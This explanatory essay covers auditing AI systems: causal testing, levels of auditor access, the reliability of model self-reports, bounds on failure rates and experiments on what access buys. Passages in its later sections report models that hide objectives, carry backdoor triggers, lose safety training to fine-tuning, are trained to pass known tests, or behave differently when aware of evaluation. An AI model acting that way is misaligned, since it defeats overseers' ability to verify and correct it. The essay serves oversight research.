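# How much of an AI system's causal structure auditors need to see, and how far its self-reports can be trusted

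## What auditors look at inside and around an AI system

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, and often of the company behind it, that gives outsiders a conclusion they can rely on. The auditor may check a particular claim, such as that a model ignores an applicant's ethnicity, or may measure the system against a law or technical standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits of the most capable systems to do both and to use information that the company does not publish. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, uses the word more broadly to include tests an outsider runs on a public product. Either kind of audit only produces information, which a regulator, a court, a customer or the company itself still has to act on.

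Many claims that auditors check are about causes. Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loan applications, and the model refuses 40% of applicants from the Dockside postcode and 20% from the Hillside postcode. Dockside applicants also carry more debt, and the bank says this explains the gap. The auditor has to find out whether the postcode itself causes refusals or is only correlated with something else that does, such as debt.

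### From application to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in a transformer, the dominant design. Software splits the loan application into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the model can connect the figure 38,000 with the word "debt" in front of it. A feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running total at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling step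 picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next token.

The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the network processes an application, and they are the same for every applicant. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an application, so they differ from one application to the next.

The sampling step matters to an auditor because it makes answers partly random. If "refuse" has a score of 2, "approve" has a score of 1 and no other token is possible, the probability of refusal is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. A setting called temperature divides the scores before this calculation; at a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give a refusal about 88% of the time. So the same application, submitted twice, can receive different decisions.

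Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can influence the decision, but it may omit other influences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats written reasoning as one more output to examine, not as an authoritative account of the underlying computation.

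In pre-training, a developer adjusts the model's weights over a very large body of text so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model with 16 billion weights, lists five later stages: mid-training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on example answers, optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each major stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. An auditor who studied only the original text could therefore miss much of what shaped the model.

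### Cause and accompaniment

An AI system's causal structure consists of the parts of the system, or of its history, that change its behaviour when someone changes them, and the steps in between. This definition borrows from a family of theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Causation and Manipulability*. Roughly, C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. In the entry's standard example, a barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure drives both, but moving the dial by hand does not cause a storm.

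Changing a supposed cause "in the right way" means changing it surgically, so that the change can reach the effect only through that cause. If an experimenter checks the air pressure first and then sets the dial to match, the dial will still predict storms, even though it doesn't cause them. Comparing real Dockside applicants with real Hillside applicants has the same flaw, because their debts differ as well as their postcodes.

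The auditor can learn more by intervening. She submits each of 1,000 applications twice, changing only the postcode. Most pairs get the same decision both times, so they don't show which postcode helps an applicant. Suppose 70 applications succeed only with the Hillside postcode and 30 only with the Dockside one. Random sampling alone would produce some flips, but about equally in both directions. McNemar's test compares the two counts: (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16, far above the 3.84 that marks significance at the usual 5% level. The postcode does cause refusals, but its average effect is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points, against a raw gap of 20. Most of the gap probably comes from another difference between the districts, and debt is the obvious candidate. In this invented case, the bank's explanation is largely right, but its model still uses the postcode.

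Arcuschin and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on seven real models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications for the lending task. With the financial details held constant, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Changing only the intended attribute was difficult. Another language model wrote the edits, and an automated quality check rejected 42% of the candidate attributes, but odd combinations still got through. One was a Hispanic-sounding name with a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the combination itself. The loan auditor faces a small version of this problem if she changes the postcode but leaves a Dockside street name in the address.

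### Where a cause can lie

Part of the answer may be in the input, though not always in the field auditors suspect. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two of Google's Gemma models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. If Dockside applicants tend to write less formally, a model could penalise them even with the postcode deleted.

Other causes lie inside the model, between the input and the decision. The postcode might raise an internal quantity that tracks neighbourhood wealth and lowers the score for "approve", or that quantity might track ethnicity instead. A model of each kind might make identical decisions on every application the auditor tries, yet a court could view the two very differently. Ferrando and colleagues show that because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, a researcher can calculate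 how much each one contributes directly to the final score. This identifies candidate causes, but to show that the suspected quantity matters, the auditor has to change it and see whether the decision changes.

Auditors can also examine the system's history and surroundings. The bank may have fine-tuned the model on its own past decisions, made by loan officers who avoided Dockside. If the gap is absent from the checkpoint before that stage and present in the one after, the stage probably introduced it. But a training stage changes many things at once, and only retraining without the Dockside records would isolate their effect. The cause may instead lie outside the weights, in a line of the standing instructions that the bank attaches to every application or in a filter that overrides the model's answer. Arcuschin and colleagues planted such biases in one model's instructions, and their method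 detected 85% of those the model was told to keep out of its reasoning. Because the method uses only inputs and outputs, it can show that an attribute shifts decisions, but not whether the instructions or the weights cause the shift.

### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can learn about these places depends on what she is allowed to inspect and change. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and added a category for material outside the model.

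| Access | What the auditor can use | Example from the loan audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of her own choosing, and the outputs | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Notice that the Dockside postcode raises the probability of refusal from 55% to 70%, even where both applications end in refusal |
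| White-box | The weights and activations, with the ability to inspect and alter them | Overwrite the internal trace of the postcode and see whether the refusal goes away |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results, and staff to question | Check whether the fine-tuning data included past refusals from Dockside |

The categories can't be ranked in a single order, because an auditor who has all the weights still can't tell from them what data produced them, and one who has all the documents can't run an experiment. The categories are also defined inconsistently. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit. They count the source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify both as outside-the-box access. A statement that an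 auditor "had white-box access" is therefore of little use unless it specifies what she received.

Some developers provide part of this access by publishing their work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model whose weights, stage checkpoints, training code and training data are all open to download, which gives anyone with the skills to use them white-box access and a good deal of outside-the-box access. If a bank builds on the model, the published material still doesn't include the bank's instructions, filters and logs, or show what its staff knew about Dockside.

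### Who counts as an auditor

A legitimate auditor needs both access and a mandate, a recognised basis for asking the questions. The mandate may be a contract, a statute or, for a product already on the market, just the public's interest in how it behaves. It limits what she can examine and when. Outsiders can test a released product uninvited, but Diakopoulos points out that they can take part in an audit before release only if the company invites them or the law requires it.

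Independence means that the auditor's income and prospects do not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They would let a company correct factual errors in a draft but not unduly influence its conclusions. They also ask for competence across AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Few single organisations have all of these skills, so they suggest subcontracting and consortia.

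Auditors who are given this access take on duties of confidentiality and security, because losing a bank's customer records or a developer's weights can do serious damage. One existing arrangement is to show the most sensitive material only to part of the team, on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

These requirements conflict, and the people who examine AI systems meet them to different degrees. A company's own testers usually have the deepest access and know the system best. But they work for an organisation that wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out. Diakopoulos prefers the word "evaluation" or "assurance" for a check by the product team itself.

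External assessors working under contract bring a fresh perspective and experience from other companies, but the company they examine often pays them and can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third parties. Independent researchers and civil-society groups don't answer to the company, and generally get only black-box access. Regulators can have grey-box or white-box access and may review logs and documents, and they don't need the company's consent where a statute gives them authority. However, they may lack the staff to use this access, and Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone can supply the necessary expertise and speed.

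### What a system states about itself

Auditors can also gather evidence by asking the model. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own reasons, states, knowledge or tendencies, such as "I refused this application because the debt ratio is too high." Dependable self-reports would save auditors a great deal of work. How far they can be trusted depends on the system's self-transparency, which is the degree to which its self-reports are accurate and are caused by what they describe.

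*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls these two conditions accuracy and grounding. The loan model shows why accuracy is not enough.

A model's report of its reasons may be false. For example, it might cite debt when the auditor finds that changing the postcode, but not the debt, reverses the decision. The religion experiment found something close to this. For one pair of applications with identical finances, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one reply and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Across the cases where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor.

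The report may also be true by coincidence. Suppose the model correctly writes "I did not consider the postcode", but only because its training data contained many such assurances. If the bank retrains the model so that the postcode starts to count, the model will still give the same assurance. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture.

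A grounded self-report changes when the state it describes changes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) contrasts two examples from Google's Gemini models. One model, asked how it had written a poem about elephants, described six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. This description most likely came from the many human accounts of writing in the training data. Another model, running at a low temperature setting, estimated that its temperature was low, citing its consistent and unadventurous recent replies. The setting affected the replies, and the replies affected the estimate, so the report was causally linked to the state it described. The link is unreliable, however, because at a high temperature the model responded to the same prompt by denying that it had a temperature parameter.

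Comșa and Shanahan accept the temperature estimate as a minimal form of introspection. Lindsey would not, because he also requires that the model's state influence its report internally, not through the model's own earlier text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same condition. The difference matters to an auditor because she can read that text too. If the model infers its state from its earlier replies, its self-report tells her little that she could not have inferred herself.

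People's self-reports were in doubt before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had played a part when interviewers asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with a plausible theory of what would cause such a choice. On this view, when an explanation is right, it is because the theory happened to fit. They had some evidence for this, since people who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences that its participants reported.

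Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report such causes accurately. A more recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of a mental process, whereas introspection is properly directed at the process itself. This may well defend introspection against the sceptics, but it helps the loan auditor less, because the auditor is asking the model about a cause.

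## Choosing the access that an audit claim requires

An auditor needs to know what she is trying to find out before she can decide what access to ask for. The question "Is the bank's model fair?" doesn't help her much, because almost any result is compatible with some meaning of "fair". A claim such as "when two applications differ only in postcode, the approval rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points" is more useful, because she can describe what she would observe if it were false. She then needs enough access to tell whether the claim is true.

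In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur express this step as a hypothesis test. They write a requirement as a function g of the system f, defined so that the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the bank, g(f) is the approval gap minus 2 points, so a gap of 1.5 passes and a gap of 4 fails. The auditor then has to choose whether to presume compliance or noncompliance until the evidence rules it out. Suppose her tests leave any gap from 0 to 4 points plausible. If she presumes compliance, the bank passes, because she can't rule out a gap of 2 points or less. If she presumes noncompliance, the bank fails on the same evidence. The choice also affects disclosure, because the bank has a reason to supply data that might narrow the range only if it would fail without it.

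Cen and Alur find this choice missing from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant", but they don't state a presumption. A statistically significant result can only count against a presumption, so if the law presumes compliance and a tool complies, its auditor could keep collecting data and never get the result the rules seem to require.

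### Five kinds of claim

To check a claim about an average, such as the approval gap, an auditor needs only black-box access to the model and applications that resemble real ones, which usually means a sample from the bank's files. Cen and Alur take the same view of Local Law 144. The law concerns outcomes, and an auditor can estimate rates by sampling, so it isn't clear that she needs stronger access once she knows the right mix of applicants.

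The reason for a single decision is harder to establish. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that the model refused her because of her debt. The auditor can resubmit the application many times with the debt lowered, then with the postcode changed, and compare the refusal rates. The auditor needs the exact input, including the bank's standing instructions, and the same model version and settings. Without these, she is explaining a different decision. If the bank also claims, for instance, that the debt figure counted only as a measure of what the applicant could afford and not as a sign of her ethnicity, the auditor has to follow the figure through the model, which takes white-box access.

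Other claims cover conditions that nobody has tested. A bank might say that its model never reveals one customer's details to another, but no number of passed tests can prove this. The auditor can replace "never" with a rate and estimate it by sampling, or she can look inside the model for evidence about inputs she hasn't tried. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider behavioural tests sufficient for putting bounds on bias and for showing that a capability is present. They consider them insufficient for showing that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it.

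The finished weights are a poor record of what training rewarded, so an auditor checking a claim about it needs the code that computed the reward and examples of the outputs it scored. Cen and Alur report that around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed ranking gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the objective could have questioned it earlier. But the same training procedure can produce many different models, so she still could not have predicted exactly how the feed would behave, and evidence of what training rewarded does not establish what the model now does.

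Company safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, staff procedures and the security around the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it, which they call an abstraction error. She may examine the safest system while a riskier one runs elsewhere, or the company may change a filter setting after she leaves. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of a program that chains many tool calls. A company may also protect its public interface well but leave the weights easy to steal, and a thief can run them without the filters. To check that safeguards work, an auditor therefore needs access to several configurations of the system, with filters on and off, and a good deal of information about the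 company.

| Claim | What would count against it | Least sufficient access |
|---|---|---|
| Average: the postcode changes approval rates by at most 2 points | A larger gap across matched applications | Black-box, with a representative sample of applications |
| One decision: debt raised the chance of this refusal | The refusal rate stays the same when the debt falls | Black-box, with the logged input, instructions, settings and model version |
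| One decision: debt counted only as a measure of affordability | The debt figure feeds an internal trace of ethnicity, and altering that trace changes the decision | White-box, with the same logs |
| Untested conditions: the model fails on fewer than one ordinary input in 100,000 | More failures than that rate allows | Black-box, with enough independent queries and evidence of what ordinary inputs look like |
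| Untested conditions: the model has no hidden objective | An internal sign of one, or an input that brings it out | None yet suffices; white-box access gives the most relevant evidence |
| Training: no stage rewarded refusals of Dockside applicants | Reward code or scored examples that favour such refusals | Outside-the-box |
| Safeguards: the bank's controls prevent leaks of customer data | A leak through any live configuration, or logs of past leaks | Black-box access to every live configuration, with filters on and off, and outside-the-box access |

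### What changing an input can show

Black-box experiments are a good way to establish that an input has an effect, as the paired loan applications did for the postcode. They don't always show the auditor how the effect comes about.

A model might treat the postcode as a sign of low income or of ethnicity. If low incomes and minority residents go together in every district the auditor tries, she can't find out which by submitting more applications from those districts. She needs an input for which the two kinds of model would give different outputs, such as the postcode of a prosperous district with a large minority population. A few such districts might show which it is without internal access.

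So black-box access is limited partly by whether the auditor can think of the right input. She will probably think to test postcodes, but she has almost no chance of finding a difference that appears only when the input contains a backdoor trigger, such as an arbitrary string of characters that someone planted during training.

### How many queries a failure rate takes

When an auditor tests a model many times and sees no failure, she can still put an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose each query has the same probability p of failure, and the queries are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

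(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can't rule out a complication rate of about 3%.

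For a bound of one in a million, the auditor needs about three million queries without a failure, which would take 35 days at one query a second. If one query fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so she needs about 4.7 million queries in all, with no second failure. Even one in a million may not be strict enough, because a service that fails at that rate would fail about a thousand times in a billion requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling becomes infeasible. At one query a second, a bound of one in a billion would take 95 years to establish.

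Some methods estimate the risk of rare failures with fewer queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probability of unwanted behaviour on any single query grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of three steps has a probability of 1 in 100 given the one before, the whole event has a probability of 1 in a million, and the auditor can estimate each step with far fewer queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient estimator. These methods save queries by adding assumptions, for example that a trend continues beyond the tested range, so an auditor should report those assumptions with the estimate.

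The 3/n rule assumes that the queries are independent. Three million queries made by rewording each of 3,000 templates a thousand times are not, and the real bound may be closer to one in a thousand. The bound also doesn't hold if the inputs in deployment differ from those in the test. If 1% of real customers write in a language that the auditor left out, the model could fail on every one of them, so its failure rate could be 1% even if the test found no failures. The rule also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

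An auditor can't bound a model's failure rate from white-box access alone. The weights determine how the model responds to every input, but she can't work through every input. Even if she could, the failure rate also depends on what users send, and the weights contain no record of that. White-box access does let her search for failures much more efficiently, and finding one shows that the model can fail. But a targeted search is not a random sample of real use, so she can't use its results to estimate how often customers will trigger a failure, even if she finds none.

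### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues make the fullest case that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. They first argue that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors rely on their own sense of what is relevant and miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), backdoors and other failures outside the usual test sets. They also point out that, in general, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing without further assumptions. The 3/n rule is consistent with this, because it relies on assumptions about sampling and gives only a statistical bound.

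They also object that a black-box auditor can't study components separately. If a system never gives instructions for making a poison, the model may lack the knowledge, or an output filter may be blocking its answers. The difference matters if the weights are stolen, because the thief could run the model without the filter. Test results also depend on who designs the questions, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaws they were meant to detect.

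They criticize black-box explanations because many techniques fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and because a model's own justifications tend not to match its reasoning. This is probably less of a problem for the paired postcode test, a controlled experiment on one input, than for methods that try to rank many inputs at once. Finally, a black-box auditor who finds a fault learns little about how to repair it. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may not remove the underlying problem.

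White-box access adds several techniques. One uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number in the model's input or interior would change a chosen output. Instead of guessing, an attacker can follow the gradients towards an input that makes the system fail. This works very well on images but less directly on text, since words don't vary continuously. For language models, an auditor can instead alter the model's activations, which makes some failures easier to find. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

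Auditors can also test a model by fine-tuning it. Developers train models to withhold harmful abilities, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring those abilities back. An auditor who fine-tunes the model learns which abilities a thief or a customer with the same access could recover.

Casper and colleagues make a more tentative argument about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Their example is a model that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect examples in which the model doesn't adapt its answers. With access to the activations, she can also train a probe, a small model that predicts the user's politics from them. If the probe fails, she has stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the information might be present in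 a form that the probe can't detect. A successful probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Outside-the-box access helps in more ordinary ways. The developer's fine-tuning code can save an auditor weeks or months of setting up her own, and internal test results show her what the company has already checked. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Documents show why a developer made a decision and what it did after a bad result.

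Casper and colleagues call deeper access necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient, and warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public unfounded confidence. An auditor doesn't always need her own copy of the weights. She may be able to run any white-box procedure through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, which they call "de facto white-box" access. They base their argument on what each technique requires. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) addresses the experimental question of how much an audit gains in practice.

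### The case for asking for less

Companies have their own reasons to prefer black-box audits. Casper and colleagues report that Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Cen and Alur defend black-box access more modestly, as the minimum for every audit, and hold that what else the auditor needs depends on the audit claim.

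Cen and Alur give several reasons for starting with black-box access. Black-box evidence comes from the system that people will actually use, whereas the same training data or architecture could have produced a different system. Black-box access also exposes fewer trade secrets and less private data. The auditor can test situations that haven't yet arisen, use the same procedure on several systems, and keep using it when a developer changes the design. Cen and Alur compare auditing a model with auditing a human hiring panel. Panel members who know about the audit can misreport their preferences, but Cen and Alur argue that a model's responses to queries are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice.

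That last argument is weaker now than it once was. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rates were low because the model was aware of being tested. If models can tell a test from real use, a black-box audit has some of the weakness of the hiring panel. The argument still holds for many narrower claims, where a model has no evident reason to behave differently when tested.

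A stronger reason for caution about internal access is that the evidence is hard to interpret. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into separate features, did worse than simple probes or even random baselines. They conclude that interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify the absence of hidden objectives on its own. They still want auditors to have internal access because some probes have performed well. In one result they cite, probes that require access to activations caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

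Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues accept that internal methods are imperfect. They differ mainly over how much access should be the default. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that has to work at scale can't be tailored to every system. This seems right for a bias audit of thousands of hiring tools. But if the claim is that one very capable model has no dangerous hidden behaviour, an audit with only black-box access misses the most important evidence, even if auditors can't yet interpret all of it.

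### Working backwards from a harm

Sometimes an auditor starts with a harm and has no claim to test yet. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) proposes tracing the harm back through everything that helped produce it. Suppose the worry is that a bank's AI assistant will email a customer's records to a stranger. The behaviour that directly causes the harm is sending the email. To do that, the assistant needs affordances, the paper's term for the resources and opportunities that let it affect the world, which here are the customer database and an email account. It also needs the capability to assemble the records and some propensity to send them.

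The next links back are the model's internal mechanism, the learning that formed it, and the data and computing power used in training. The last links are human decisions about security, deployment and training, and the institutions in which people made them. At each link, the auditor can write down a claim and the access it requires. An auditor can check "the assistant can't send email outside the bank" by looking at its permissions, but "the assistant has no tendency to disclose records" requires far more access. The bank can block this route to the harm by removing the email account, without anyone having to understand the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes giving a system new affordances.

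They also separate three senses of capability that a test can easily confuse. An absolute capability is anything the system could do with suitable resources. A contextual capability is something it can do now with the resources it has, and a reachable capability is something it could do by first obtaining more. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with web access it can find a calculator. An auditor who tests the bank's assistant offline therefore can't assume that her results will hold once the assistant has web access.

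The method leads to five types of audit: evaluations of the AI system, and audits of security, deployment, training design and governance. It helps an auditor avoid overlooking a link, but it doesn't show which link caused a particular harm. To find that out, she still has to change something and observe the result. The method focuses on catastrophic risk, not bias in lending, and gives little weight to cost or political viability. The 2023 paper also acknowledges the method's weakest point. Behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one, and the paper describes the study of internal mechanisms as being in its infancy.

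### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 would give auditors and companies a standard vocabulary. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. They separate access to the model, information about it and time for testing, because more of one generally doesn't replace another. For example, an auditor who can only query the model would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even with the full dataset. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about the company as a whole.

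| Level | What the auditor sees | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, written reasoning and versions without safety training; the system prompt; brief statements about internal tests | Whether the model has obvious vulnerabilities |
| AL2 | In addition, output probabilities, sampling controls, filter responses and fine-tuning on her own data; descriptions of the company's test methods | How capable the model is, with more reliable estimates, and how its safeguards hold up under targeted attack |
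| AL3 | In addition, all activations and gradients; a detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | The most accurate estimate of what the model can do, and whether the company's reported results are sound |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months of black-box access to one system, with output scores and written reasoning; some documents and interviews | That she found no glaring problem in this system, taking the company's statements largely at face value |
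| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box access to one or more systems; safety documents, decision records, staff interviews and part of the training data | Whether practice matched policy in the areas she sampled, assuming that the company isn't actively deceiving her |
| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Whether the company has concealed a major training run or misrepresented its practices, barring very sophisticated deception |
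| AAL-4 | In addition, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Whether the company has kept to agreed limits, even if it has tried hard to cheat |

The lower levels correspond only roughly. An AAL-1 auditor sees output scores, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, and an AAL-2 auditor reads governance records that AL2 does not include. Above AAL-3, the auditor gains little access to the model because she already has all of it. The added assurance comes from checking that the company has shown her everything. A claim about one model's capabilities may therefore need AL3 but not AAL-4, while a treaty limiting secret training runs would depend much more on the computing records and inspections.

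Time is often the scarcest of the three resources that Charnock and colleagues consider. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. With so little time, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Access to output probabilities can save some time by giving them precise estimates from fewer samples. Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 within reach for leading companies, but found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed model.

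Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper levels. At the time, they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but they thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

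### Putting the access on record

Readers of an audit can judge its conclusion only if they know what the auditor saw. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record of who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The record should include the conditions under which the findings expire, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new deployment setting. Listing these conditions would help when filters change after the audit.

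Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated but only 0.35 for access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and none gave a full account of it. The reports averaged 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the work, so a report that nobody had reviewed could still score 2 for review if it explained why.

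## Experiments on how much access improves an audit

Most arguments about access concern what each technique requires. Regulators deciding what access to demand, and companies deciding what to offer, also need to know how much the added access improves the audit. Researchers have begun to measure this by simulating auditors who receive different amounts of information, or by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it. The results depend heavily on the claim being audited, and for some claims deeper access helps less than its advocates expect.

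### Trading access against data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho point out that the dispute over access has neglected data and computing power. An auditor who has only outputs, but thousands of them, might do as well as one who reads the activations behind a handful. They propose seven steps for finding out:

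1. Choose what the auditor is trying to measure, such as the approval gap between two groups.
2. Choose a score for how well she measures it, such as the average error of her estimate.
3. Design a probe that takes whatever the auditor can obtain from the model and returns an estimate. Train it on examples with known answers.
4. List the auditor's resources and pick several amounts of each.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of amounts.
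6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a poor design doesn't look like a lack of resources.
7. Draw level curves, which join the combinations that give the same score.

A level curve joins the combinations of queries and access that give the same audit quality. If one curve passes through both "many queries, little access" and "few queries, more access", the auditor can make up for fewer queries with more access, and the curve shows how much more is needed. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit. The scores are lower bounds on what an auditor with those resources could achieve, because someone might always invent a better probe.

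The experiments vary access, data and compute. Access starts with the model's final output, then adds its output scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers (those between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. Data is measured by the number of queries, and compute by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five input numbers, to have gaps of different sizes between two groups. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.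 An auditor checking a bank's approval rates should probably ask for more applications before asking for activations.

### Detecting a swapped response

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. To make this hard to notice, the experimenters chose a substitute input that was close to the real one but produced the opposite decision with similar confidence. They used 1,500 small classifiers.

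The metric for this task was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a probe gives three swapped responses suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The swapped response has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a swapped and an honest response, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

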